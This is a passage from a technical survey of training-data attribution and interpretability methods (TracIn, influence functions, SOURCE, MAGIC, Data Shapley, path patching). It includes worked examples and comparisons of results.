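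In a small network that sorted news articles, this ratio was 16,789 for the bias parameters and 2,555 for the weights. Only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases, but they had a large effect on the scores. Yeh and colleagues removed the strongest proponents of a test article from the training data, retrained the network, and recorded the change in its output for the correct label. The output fell by 0.036 on average when the scores included the biases, and by 0.065 when they did not.

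They then compared the layers without the biases. If the scores are good, removing proponents should give a large negative number and removing opponents a large positive one.

| Parameters used for the scores | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
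| Third layer | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The last layer did badly, and removing the training examples it identified as opponents made the predictions worse. Yeh and colleagues say that the first layer beat all the layers together, but the two results are nearly equal. The better-supported conclusion is that a user who can use only one layer should not choose the last.

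TracIn-WE uses only the gradients of the word embeddings. An example's gradient is zero for every word it doesn't contain, so the dot product depends only on the words that the training and test texts share. The dot product can also be split into a score for each word. For example, one training comment was an opponent of two toxic comments, mainly through the word "lazy" in one case and "end" in the other.

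The embedding gradients also depend on context, because they pass back through all the later layers. The word "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between two sentences that both used it as a negation, but only $-0.05$ when one of them used it in "not only".

With BERT, a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, removing the strongest proponents lowered the output by 0.100 with TracIn-WE and 0.013 with last-layer TracIn. Removing the strongest opponents raised it by 0.149 and 0.023, respectively. The advantage was smaller with RoBERTa, a related model. There, removing proponents and opponents changed the output by $-0.030$ and 0.033 with TracIn-WE, and by $-0.011$ and 0.023 with last-layer influence functions.

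TracIn-WE can work for texts that share few words, because every input contains the same start and end tokens. But Yeh and colleagues showed this with the embeddings frozen during fine-tuning. When they let the embeddings change, removing examples that shared few words had no effect on the predictions, whichever method was used to select them. They also caution that the last layer may be a reasonable choice for networks that generate text, or when a developer trains only that layer.

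The last layer's success at finding wrong labels in CIFAR-10 doesn't contradict these results. Self-influence adds up squares, which can't cancel.

### The path kernel

TracIn explains a change in the loss. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Pedro Domingos uses a similar sum to explain a change in the prediction. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) describes a kernel machine as a model that compares a new input with each training example using a similarity function, called the kernel, and adds up the results with a weight for each example. People usually choose the kernel by hand before training.

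Domingos starts from the gradient kernel, which compares two inputs by how the parameters affect the model's outputs for them:

$$K_t(x, x_n) = \nabla_w f_t(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_t(x_n).$$

Here $f_t$ is the model at time $t$. The path kernel is the integral of $K_t$ over the training trajectory. If training follows the gradient continuously and uses all the data at once, then for the loss $\frac{1}{2}(f(x) - y)^2$, the chain rule gives

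$$f_T(x) - f_0(x) = -\sum_{n} \int_0^T \big(f_t(x_n) - y_n\big)\, K_t(x, x_n)\, dt.$$

At each moment of training, each training example contributes its error multiplied by its similarity to the new input. TracIn's dot product multiplies the same two factors by the error on the test example. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that a changing learning rate only adds a weight inside the integral.

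Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to kernel machines, which he describes as simply memorising the data and predicting with a similarity function. The formula is sound under its assumptions, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. As Domingos acknowledges, writing it as a kernel machine requires giving each training example a weight that depends on the new input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has fixed weights. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) reports that researchers still disagree about whether the formula describes a broader class of models.

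The kernel also depends on training, so a network that has learned to recognise wheels may treat two cars as similar because both have wheels. The network may therefore have learned features even though its prediction can be rewritten as a sum of similarities.

Even as a method of attribution, the sum has a problem when training examples conflict, because their scores can keep growing in magnitude after the prediction has settled. If we train the model $f(x) = wx$ on A and B together, again from $w = 0$, A pulls the parameter up and B pulls it down, and it settles at 0.5. The path kernel still keeps adding to A's positive score and B's negative one. At time 10, or about 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, A scores about 5.25 and B about $-4.75$ for a prediction of 0.5. At time 20, the scores are about 10.25 and $-9.75$, and the prediction is the same.

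The advice that late checkpoints add little to TracIn scores holds only if the network ends up fitting each example individually, because training can converge while the gradients for individual examples stay large.

A further objection is that real training moves in finite steps, not continuously. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes the continuous approximation by treating each step as a straight line between two sets of parameters. Along that line, the gradients for the training examples stay fixed at their starting values, while the gradient for the test input varies and has to be integrated. This gives an exact sum of kernel machines, one per step.

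The same idea fixes the two-step example. During A's step, the test gradient goes from $-1$ to $-0.9$, with an average of $-0.95$. Multiplying by the distance of 0.1 gives the exact credit of 0.095. During B's step the average is $-0.905$, which gives $-0.00905$. This method needs several test gradients per step instead of one.

### Crediting parameters instead of examples

Every term in TracIn's dot product belongs to one training example and one parameter. Adding up over the parameters gives the example's score. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, add up the other way, to find how much each parameter contributes to the drop in loss. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, credits parameter $i$ at step $t$ with

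$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L(w_t)}{\partial w_i}\,\big(w_{t+1,i} - w_{t,i}\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss over the whole training set. A negative value means that the parameter helped to reduce the loss. The formula uses the parameter's actual movement, so it works with any optimiser.

This is close to Integrated Gradients, with parameters in place of features and the training trajectory in place of the straight line. Again, completeness is exact only for the integral. Lan and colleagues found that the first-order sum was badly wrong at ordinary learning rates. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, it gave a total drop in loss almost 13 times the true one. Across nine combinations of network and optimiser, the overestimates ranged from 75% to more than 4,200%.

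These figures are for the training loss, not a single test example, but TracIn makes the same approximation and so may have similar errors. Its totals could be far too large even with a correlation of 0.978 on MNIST. Nearly all the errors in these figures have the same sign as in the two-step example, probably because the loss again tends to curve upwards along the path.

To correct this, Lan and colleagues take the gradient at the start, middle and end of each step and average them with weights of 1, 4 and 1. They divide the step further if the error is still too large. This reduced the total error to below 0.3% in every case. The method needs gradients over the entire training set at every step, so they used it only on small and medium-sized networks.

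Accurate accounting showed that learning was very noisy. In a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that affected the loss reduced it, and the rest increased it. Hardly any parameter reduced the loss consistently. In the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a parameter reversed direction about once every seven steps.

Whole layers could also increase the loss on balance, as the first and last layers did in ten training runs of that ResNet. Every other layer reduced it. This pattern didn't appear in two simpler networks trained on MNIST with stochastic gradient descent, where every layer reduced the loss.

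Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates came too late. Their optimiser used momentum, which mixes in earlier gradients, so each update relied on information that was on average nine steps old. When they shortened this delay for the last layer alone, its contribution improved almost in proportion, and it began to lower the loss. But the neighbouring layers then lowered the loss less, and eventually started to raise it.

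They also tried freezing the harmful layers at their random starting values. Freezing the last layer lowered the final training loss. Freezing the first layer removed its harmful contribution too, but the network did no better because the other layers then reduced the loss less.

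## Credit during training and the effect of removing an example

A TracIn score estimates how much the test loss fell at the training steps that used a particular example. Someone who has to delete the example needs to know its leave-one-out effect instead, which is how much the trained model would differ if the example had never been in the training data. To measure this effect, a developer retrains the model without the example and compares the test losses of the two models.

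In the two-step run, training on A and then B took the parameter from 0 to 0.1 to 0.09, and the test loss from 0.5 to 0.405 to 0.41405. Without A, B's step starts at $w = 0$, where the model already gives the right answer for B, so the parameter doesn't move and the loss stays at 0.5. Removing A therefore raises the final loss by 0.08595. This is less than the 0.095 credited to A during training, because B's step raised the loss only after A had moved the parameter. Without B, the final loss is 0.405, which is 0.00905 lower.

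For B, the credit and the leave-one-out effect are the same size. This always holds for an example that training uses only in the last step, because there are no later steps for its removal to change. The two leave-one-out effects add up to 0.0769, but training lowered the loss by 0.08595, so leave-one-out effects don't satisfy completeness.

### Duplicates and preparatory examples

The gap is much larger when the training data contain duplicates. Suppose the data consist of two copies of A, and training alternates between them until $w$ settles at 1 and the test loss reaches 0. If we remove one copy, the other still takes $w$ to 1, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0. If we remove both, the loss stays at 0.5. The exact credit during training is 0.276 for the copy used first and 0.224 for the other, and these add up to the full 0.5 drop in loss.

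If a company paid for data by leave-one-out effect, two people who had each supplied the same useful photograph would get nothing, because removing either copy leaves the other in the training set. Credit during training is a more sensible basis for payment in this case, but the leave-one-out effect of zero correctly shows that deleting one of the photographs won't change the model.

Credit during training can also be zero for an example that matters a great deal. Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, which both start at 0. Example C has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(u - 1)^2$. Example D and the test example both have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.5, C's step raises $u$ to 0.5, but $uv$ is still 0, so the test loss doesn't change and C gets no credit. D's step then raises $v$ to 0.25, the test loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.383, and D gets all the credit.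 But if we remove C, both of D's slopes are 0 and the model learns nothing, so the final test loss is 0.5, the same as if we had removed D.

Something similar probably happens when a language model learns grammar from one set of texts and facts from another. The credit reflects when the loss fell, and it can leave out earlier steps that made the fall possible.

Leave-one-out effects suit a developer who can change the data and retrain. Someone dividing up what a finished run achieved can use credit, as long as they accept that preparatory examples may get too little. When a deletion request covers everything one person wrote, as it often does, the developer needs the effect of removing all of it together, which can differ greatly from the sum of the separate effects.

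### Influence functions

Measuring every leave-one-out effect on CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics, replace those runs with a derivative. They estimate how the best parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less, then extend that shift to full removal. If $w^*$ minimises the average loss over $N$ training examples, the estimated rise in test loss from removing $z$ is

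$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \ell(w^*, z') \cdot H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(w^*, z).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Without $z$, the other examples' gradients no longer sum to zero, so the parameters shift until they do. The same gradient causes a larger shift in directions where the loss curves less, which is why the formula divides by the curvature.

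The estimate can be very accurate. With 50 copies of A and 50 of B, the best parameter is 0.5. The formula predicts that removing one copy of A raises the test loss by 0.0025, and the actual rise is 0.00254.

The formula assumes that training reached a minimum and that there is only one. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, call this unrealistic for neural networks, where people use the final parameters in place of $w^*$. The two-step run, for example, stops at 0.09, far from the minimum at 0.5, and the formula gives A an effect of 0.414, almost five times the true 0.086.

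The formula also does not depend on when the model trained on an example. If a developer trains a model on one dataset and then on another, influence functions treat the two as a single dataset and assume that the final parameters are optimal for it. This assumption is unlikely to hold if training on the second dataset made the model forget part of the first.

### Carrying an effect through the later steps

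The alternative is to follow the change step by step, a technique called unrolled differentiation. Give example $z$ a weight of $1 + \varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = 0$ is the actual run and $\varepsilon = -1$ removes the example. If training uses $z$ at step $k$, the update is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta_k (1 + \varepsilon)\, \nabla \ell(w_k, z).$$

Per unit of $\varepsilon$, this step shifts the parameters by $\delta = -\eta_k \nabla \ell(w_k, z)$. The next step then starts from a slightly different place. Its gradient differs by about $H_{k+1}\delta$, where $H_{k+1}$ is the Hessian of the loss on the data used in that step. After the update, the shift is

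$$\delta - \eta_{k+1} H_{k+1}\, \delta = (I - \eta_{k+1} H_{k+1})\, \delta.$$

Every later step multiplies the shift by another factor of this kind. To get the estimated rise in test loss from removing $z$, set $\varepsilon = -1$, multiply by the test gradient at the end of training, and add up the steps that used $z$:

$$\nabla \ell(w_T, z') \cdot \sum_{k:\, z_k = z} \eta_k\, (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{k+1} H_{k+1})\, \nabla \ell(w_k, z).$$

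One step comes after A's, and its curvature is 1, so the factor is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The estimate is $(-0.91) \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times (-1) = 0.0819$, close to the true value of 0.08595. The remaining error comes from treating full removal as a small change.

The factors determine how much of an example's effect remains after later training steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, a hundred later steps multiply the shift by $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. With a curvature of 0.01, about 90% of the shift remains. TracIn has no such factors, so it doesn't reduce an early example's credit even if later steps erase its effect.

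Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, used this idea to find harmful examples. Their method retraces training step by step, using the intermediate model from each step, and estimates how the result would differ if one example had been left out. They report that removing the examples it flagged improved models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The drawback is that retracing the run requires storing the parameters from every step. Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. For larger networks, Hara and colleagues considered retracing only the last epoch, or pass through the data, but that misses the effect an example had at the beginning of training. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) builds on their method and aims to reduce the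 storage it needs.

HyDRA (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *HYDRA*) speeds up the calculation by setting every Hessian to zero. Each factor becomes the identity, so shifts neither shrink nor grow. The result is almost TracIn, except that at every step HyDRA uses the test gradient from the end of training, while TracIn uses the test gradient from that step. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the error is bounded under certain conditions, but it may still not be small, and without the Hessians the method can't account for forgetting.

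Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, keeps the curvature but averages it. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies an earlier shift by about $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$. The shifts that start inside the segment add up to the gradient times

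$$\eta \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (1 - \eta\sigma)^j = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

Influence functions use $1/\sigma$ instead, which is the limit as training runs forever. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the two agree when the curvature $\sigma$ is 1. When $\sigma$ is 0.01, SOURCE uses about 9.5 and influence functions use 100, even though the run was much too short for the parameters to move that far. Influence functions are therefore roughly a special case of SOURCE, with a single segment and a run long enough to converge.

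SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints. With six, the number used in most of the experiments, it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions. It assumes that gradients and Hessians at different steps are statistically independent, which is not strictly true because each step starts where the last one ended.

The two-step run is small enough to compare most of these calculations. Positive numbers mean that the example helped.

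| Calculation | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credit during training | 0.095 | −0.00905 | 0.08595 |
| True effect of removal | 0.08595 | −0.00905 | 0.0769 |
| Unrolled differentiation | 0.0819 | −0.0091 | 0.0728 |
| HyDRA | 0.091 | −0.0091 | 0.0819 |
| Influence function at the final parameters | 0.414 | −0.041 | 0.373 |

### Random order and random starting points

Leave-one-out effects also depend on the order of the data. If B comes before A, removing B has no effect, whereas in the original order it lowered the loss by 0.00905. Real training runs involve far more of this randomness, because developers usually start from random parameters and shuffle the data, so two runs on identical data end with different models.

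Leave-one-out effects are hard to measure in neural networks because removing one example out of 50,000 changes the model very little. Bae and colleagues cite a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that the variation between runs often obscures that change. The usual remedy is to retrain many times with and without the example and compare the averages, but this multiplies an already large amount of computation.

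Averaging also changes what the number means. It measures what the example does in a typical run, and a user may care about the one model that a company actually released. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two with a standard decomposition. If $f$ is the test loss after a random run on some dataset and $\hat f$ is a prediction of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

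A better attribution method can reduce the first term. It can't touch the second, which is the variation between runs on the same data.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. To retrain without some examples, they give those examples zero weight and change nothing else. A perfect method for this setting would also solve the older problem, since a user could average its predictions over many runs. The reverse doesn't hold, because the average doesn't determine how one run behaves. However, a developer who deletes data and retrains with a new shuffle will not get the model that the fixed-run prediction describes.

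### The linear datamodeling score

Since single removals are so noisy, researchers mostly test attribution methods by removing many examples at once. The common measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it for one test example:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, typically 100 to 300 of them.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output for the test example, averaging over several runs if the target is the typical run.
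3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs. This compares only their order, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.

Researchers then average the result over many test examples. The test takes a lot of compute. For CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of 100 subsets, or 2,000 networks in all.

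The comparison used FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, and subsets with half of the training data. TRAK, one of the methods compared, is related to influence functions and compresses gradients by random projection.

| Method | Information used | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of last-layer activations | Final model | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | Final model, with approximate curvature | 0.08 | 0.26 |
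| HyDRA | Every step, no curvature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | Six checkpoints, no curvature | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | Final model, with curvature | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints, with curvature | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Influence functions, which use the final checkpoint, did better here than TracIn and HyDRA, which use the trajectory alone. Chen, Li and colleagues had reported that HyDRA estimated contributions better than influence functions, but they used different tests, and Bae and colleagues used a later approximation of the Hessian. SOURCE, which combines the trajectory with curvature, did best. Some of its advantage may come simply from averaging over several checkpoints, which smooths out noise.

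TracIn's LDS hardly improved when Bae and colleagues averaged its scores over ten runs, so noise is probably not its main problem. The LDS tests predictions about the effect of removing examples, while TracIn measures their credit during training. A low LDS is therefore a good reason not to use TracIn to predict the effect of deleting data, but it is weak evidence about whether TracIn's record of the run is accurate.

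The ranking changed when training stopped early. Bae and colleagues trained networks for three epochs on two datasets in which 30% of the target values or labels were wrong. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In linear models, SOURCE's lead over influence functions shrank as training went on, which fits the theory. SOURCE also did well at tracing a final model's behaviour to data from an earlier stage of training, for example when a network had learned first from digits rotated by several angles and then from digits rotated by 30 degrees.

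The developers ran these experiments themselves, on models with up to 120 million parameters. With scores combined over ten runs, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10.

When the subsets left out only one example, every method's LDS dropped sharply. For linear models trained to the minimum, which do not vary between runs, influence functions instead scored higher when fewer examples were removed. This suggests that the drop in neural networks comes mostly from noise in the retrained models.

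The LDS can also miss the joint effect of duplicates. A test that removes a random 1% of the data removes both copies of a duplicated example in only about one of every 10,000 draws. A method that gives each copy a score of 0 will therefore look almost perfect, even if removing both copies would have a large effect. A test that removes half of the data, like Bae and colleagues', removes both copies in about a quarter of the draws, so it is more sensitive to joint effects.

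### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the product of Hessian factors without SOURCE's approximations. It starts with the test gradient at the end of training and goes through the training steps in reverse, multiplying by each step's factor and recording how much the weight of each example in that step's batch affected the test loss. One backward pass gives the derivative of the test loss with respect to every training example's weight.

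Storing all the intermediate states would be impossible for a large model, so the algorithm recomputes them as needed. For a run of $T$ steps, it keeps a number of states proportional to $\log T$ and needs about as much computation as $T + T \log T$ training steps. It also handles Adam exactly by treating the optimiser's running averages as part of the state, which avoids TracIn's mismatch between the gradient and the direction in which Adam moves the parameters.

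In tests on fixed runs with a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instructions and example answers, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also on the right scale, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions of TRAK and influence functions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

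These figures aren't comparable with those for FashionMNIST, because the earlier test removed half of the data and averaged over runs. The fixed-run test also favors MAGIC, because the competing methods are meant to predict the average over runs.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each run. Ilyas co-wrote the paper, so this isn't an independent check.

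| Model and data | LDS with 1% removed | LDS with 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, ten seeds | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, four seeds | 0.995 | 0.996 |

MAGIC is a linear approximation, and Ilyas and Engstrom expect it to become less accurate as the share of removed examples grows. On the language model, its accuracy does not decline with removals of up to 5%, perhaps because fine-tuning on 2,048 passages changes a pretrained model only slightly. Both language-model results cover only fine-tuning. They show that a developer can trace the effects of a short final stage, which is much easier than tracing a whole pretraining run.

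Linearity can fail completely for an example that the model has fitted perfectly. Suppose A is the only training example and training continues until $w = 1$. If A's weight is halved, training still reaches $w = 1$, only more slowly, so the derivative of the final test loss with respect to that weight is 0. If A is removed, $w$ stays at 0 and the test loss is 0.5. A method based on this derivative cannot predict the effect of removing A, even if it computes the derivative exactly.

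MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was enough to train for a few hundred steps first and start the analysis from there, but the scores then leave out any effect the data had during those steps.

For one test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model, which came to 15 minutes on one high-end chip for CIFAR-10. TRAK and influence functions took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every test example, so 1,000 test examples take as long as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the running time of the other methods stays roughly constant.

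A single backward pass can also start from any weighted sum of test gradients, so finding which examples affect the average test loss takes only one backward pass. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues estimate separate scores for many test examples from a smaller number of well-chosen sums. Each sum also requires a forward pass that carries derivatives through training.

They introduce two methods for choosing the sums, MAGE and SPELL. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 sums, MAGE recovered the full table of influences with a relative error of 16%, but its LDS was only 0.34. The test images with the largest influences dominate the error, so a table can have a low overall error and still be almost useless for most images. SPELL gives every test example equal importance. Its LDS was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories, with a fifth of the backward passes that MAGIC needs. SPELL is still much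 less accurate than MAGIC, so accurate individual explanations for many test examples still require a lot of computation.

### Shapley values for training data

None of these methods for estimating removal satisfies completeness, so a company that wants to divide a payment among data suppliers needs another rule. It could use the Shapley value, with training examples in place of features. This requires a utility, which assigns a number to every subset of the data. In Data Shapley, the standard version, the utility of a subset is the performance of a model trained on it. For a given utility, the Shapley value is the only score that satisfies the training-data versions of four axioms: dummy, symmetry, linearity and completeness. Symmetry requires equal scores for two examples that make the same difference to every subset. Linearity means that the scores for separate test examples add up to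 the scores for the whole test set. Leave-one-out effects satisfy all of these axioms except completeness.

Data Shapley requires retraining on a huge number of subsets, and it describes the training procedure instead of one particular model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, therefore define a utility for each step of a single run. Suppose a step used a batch of examples. The utility of a subset is the drop in test loss that the step would have produced with only those examples, starting from the parameters that the run had actually reached. An example's score, its In-Run Data Shapley value, is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps. (The paper's formulas use the change in loss, which reverses the signs.)

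The Shapley value is one way to divide a drop in loss among the members of a batch. Suppose one step at $w = 0$ uses two copies of A, and each copy moves the parameter by 0.1. The test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.32, a drop of 0.18. If the copies were applied one at a time, the first would lower the loss by 0.095 and the second by a further 0.085. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders, so each copy gets 0.09.

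Calculating this for every subset of a large batch would take too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate the loss near the current parameters. With a first-order approximation, an example's score is TracIn's sum of gradient dot products over the actual training steps. A second-order approximation adds the curvature terms and splits the interaction between two examples equally between them. On GPT-2, the error in the estimated loss change for a step was generally below 10% with the first-order version and below 4% with the second-order one.

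The Shapley axioms leave the choice of utility open, so the Shapley value's uniqueness doesn't remove the uncertainty about which attribution framework to use, although Wang and colleagues say it does. In the two-step run, Data Shapley compares models trained on A, on B, on both and on neither, and gives A about 0.0905 and B about $-0.0045$. In-Run Data Shapley gives A 0.095 and B $-0.00905$. Both pairs add up to 0.08595 and satisfy all four axioms, each for its own utility.

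The in-run utility does not measure the performance of any model trained on a subset of the examples. It counts B as harmful by itself because B's step started from the parameter value that A had produced, even though a model trained on B alone would not have changed. For the same reason, In-Run Data Shapley gives no credit to example C, which made D's step possible.

Symmetry also guarantees equal scores only for examples that are interchangeable in the run, so identical copies can get different scores. Two copies in the same batch get equal scores, but if the run uses them in consecutive steps, the first gets 0.095 and the second 0.077. Someone paid for the second copy based on its score might reasonably call this unfair.

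The main advantage is speed. Wang and colleagues compute the dot products during ordinary training, and report that with enough memory the fastest version takes no longer than training alone. However, *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the test examples must be available before training starts. A user who wants to explain a surprising answer from a finished model would have to repeat the run. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses Adam.

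Wang and colleagues applied In-Run Data Shapley to the pretraining of GPT-2 on the Pile, a large collection of text. General text contributed most early in training, whatever the test text was about, and text on the same subject as the test text contributed most later. A ranking from the final checkpoint alone can't show this change.

About 16% of the text had a negative score, even though the Pile had already been filtered several times. Training without that text made the loss fall faster and gave a better model. This retraining test supports using the scores to filter data in bulk, but it doesn't show that each score predicts the effect of removing one passage.

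They also found that a training text contributed substantially to the model's performance on a complete rewrite of it, and they argue that some copyright owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The measurement doesn't settle whether those owners should be paid, because a text could have high credit but a leave-one-out effect close to zero if the model would have learned the same thing from many other texts on the same subject. Whether royalties should depend on credit or on the leave-one-out effect would then be a legal question.

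## Path patching: testing computational paths by substitution

Neither Integrated Gradients nor TracIn shows which parts of a network connect the input to the output. To find those parts, researchers usually change a value inside the network and measure how the output changes. Path patching changes the value on some routes through the network and leaves it unchanged on the others.

### Activation patching

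The simplest form of substitution is activation patching, which replaces the output of a whole component:

1. Run the network on the reference input and on the counterfactual input, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the network on the reference input again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the counterfactual run.
3. Compute everything after that component as usual, and compare the result with the original output.

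If the output changes, the component carries information that differs between the two inputs and affects the output. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes this as a way to find the components needed for a correct answer.

Researchers also patch activations from a donor prompt into a run on another prompt to see whether this rescues the model's answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires each rescue to beat two controls. One control uses a donor prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, and the other patches the same number of randomly chosen components.

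Activation patching can't separate the routes that leave a component. Take the earlier example, a network of two layers that each add their result to their input,

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x,$$

where $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(u) = u^2$. The reference input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. On the reference input, $f_0$ returns 2, $f_1$ receives 3 and returns 9, and the output is $9 + 2 + 1 = 12$. On the counterfactual input, every value is 0.

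Suppose we want to know how much $f_1$ depends on $f_0$. Patching $f_0$ lowers the output to 2, but part of that drop occurs because $f_0$ also adds 2 directly to the output. Patching $f_1$ lowers the output to 3, but this also removes what $f_1$ gets directly from the input.

### Giving each path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues separate the routes by copying. Wherever two later components use the same value, each gets its own copy of everything that produced that value, all the way back to the input. When no two components share a value any more, the computational graph has become a tree, with one copy of the input for each computational path:

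$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

If all four copies have the same value, this is the original network. To patch only the path through $f_0$ into $f_1$, we set $x_3$ to 0 and keep the others at 1. Then $f_1$ receives 1 instead of 3, and the output is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$.

| What carries the counterfactual value | Copies set to 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 12 |
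| Path through $f_0$ into $f_1$ | $x_3$ | 4 |
| Path straight into $f_1$ | $x_2$ | 7 |
| Path through $f_0$ straight to the output | $x_1$ | 10 |
| Path from input straight to output | $x_0$ | 11 |
| Node $f_0$ | $x_1$, $x_3$ | 2 |
| Node $f_1$ | $x_2$, $x_3$ | 3 |

Patching a node is the same as patching every path through it. Path patching can therefore test any claim about nodes, as well as claims that node patching can't test. (The four single-path drops add up to 16 rather than 12, because the two routes into $f_1$ interact.)

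The number of paths doubles with every layer that adds its result to its input. GPT-2 small, a language model with 24 such layers, has about 17 million paths even without dividing the layers into smaller components. Software can avoid building a tree of all these paths because every patched path uses the same counterfactual input, so it computes a value such as $f_0(0)$ once and reuses it.

Using the same counterfactual input also avoids some misleading results. Suppose one route carries $x$ to the output and another carries $-x$, so they always cancel. If both values come from the same counterfactual, they still cancel, and the test correctly finds no effect from the pair. If they come from different counterfactuals, for example 3 on one route and $-5$ on the other, the output changes to $-2$ and the pair wrongly appears to have an effect.

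### Pearl's path-specific effect

Judea Pearl had already defined the effect of a cause along selected paths. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that can cause headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect their recovery. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. To find out, it needs to compare outcomes with and without the drug while each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Giving nobody aspirin wouldn't answer the question, because some patients take it for other reasons.

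Measuring a path-specific effect means switching off a path instead of fixing a variable. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) gives the general rule that everything behaves as if the cause had one value along the selected paths and the other value along all other paths. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

Strictly, this effect is the patched output minus the reference output, which is $4 - 12 = -8$ for the path through $f_0$ into $f_1$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead say that the effect is the output of the patched network itself.

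Copying also lets us choose combinations of paths that we can't choose by selecting edges of the graph, as Pearl does. If the graph has a node for the sum $f_0(x) + x$, the path through $f_0$ into $f_1$ and the path from the input straight to the output together use every edge, so selecting their edges selects all four paths. In the copied graph, we can set $x_3$ and $x_0$ to 0 without changing the other two.

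Path-specific effects are hard to measure in patients. As Pearl notes, measuring them would generally require observing the same person both treated and untreated, and some can't be estimated from observational data even in simple causal models. In a neural network, a researcher can run both inputs, save every value and combine the saved values freely.

### Average unexplained effect

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a hypothesis as a claim that a chosen set of paths accounts for a behaviour on a particular dataset. To test it, they feed the reference input to the chosen paths and the counterfactual input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

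Write $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ for the output of the patched network, where $x_r$ is the reference input and $x_c$ is the counterfactual. The average unexplained effect (AUE) is

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big],$$

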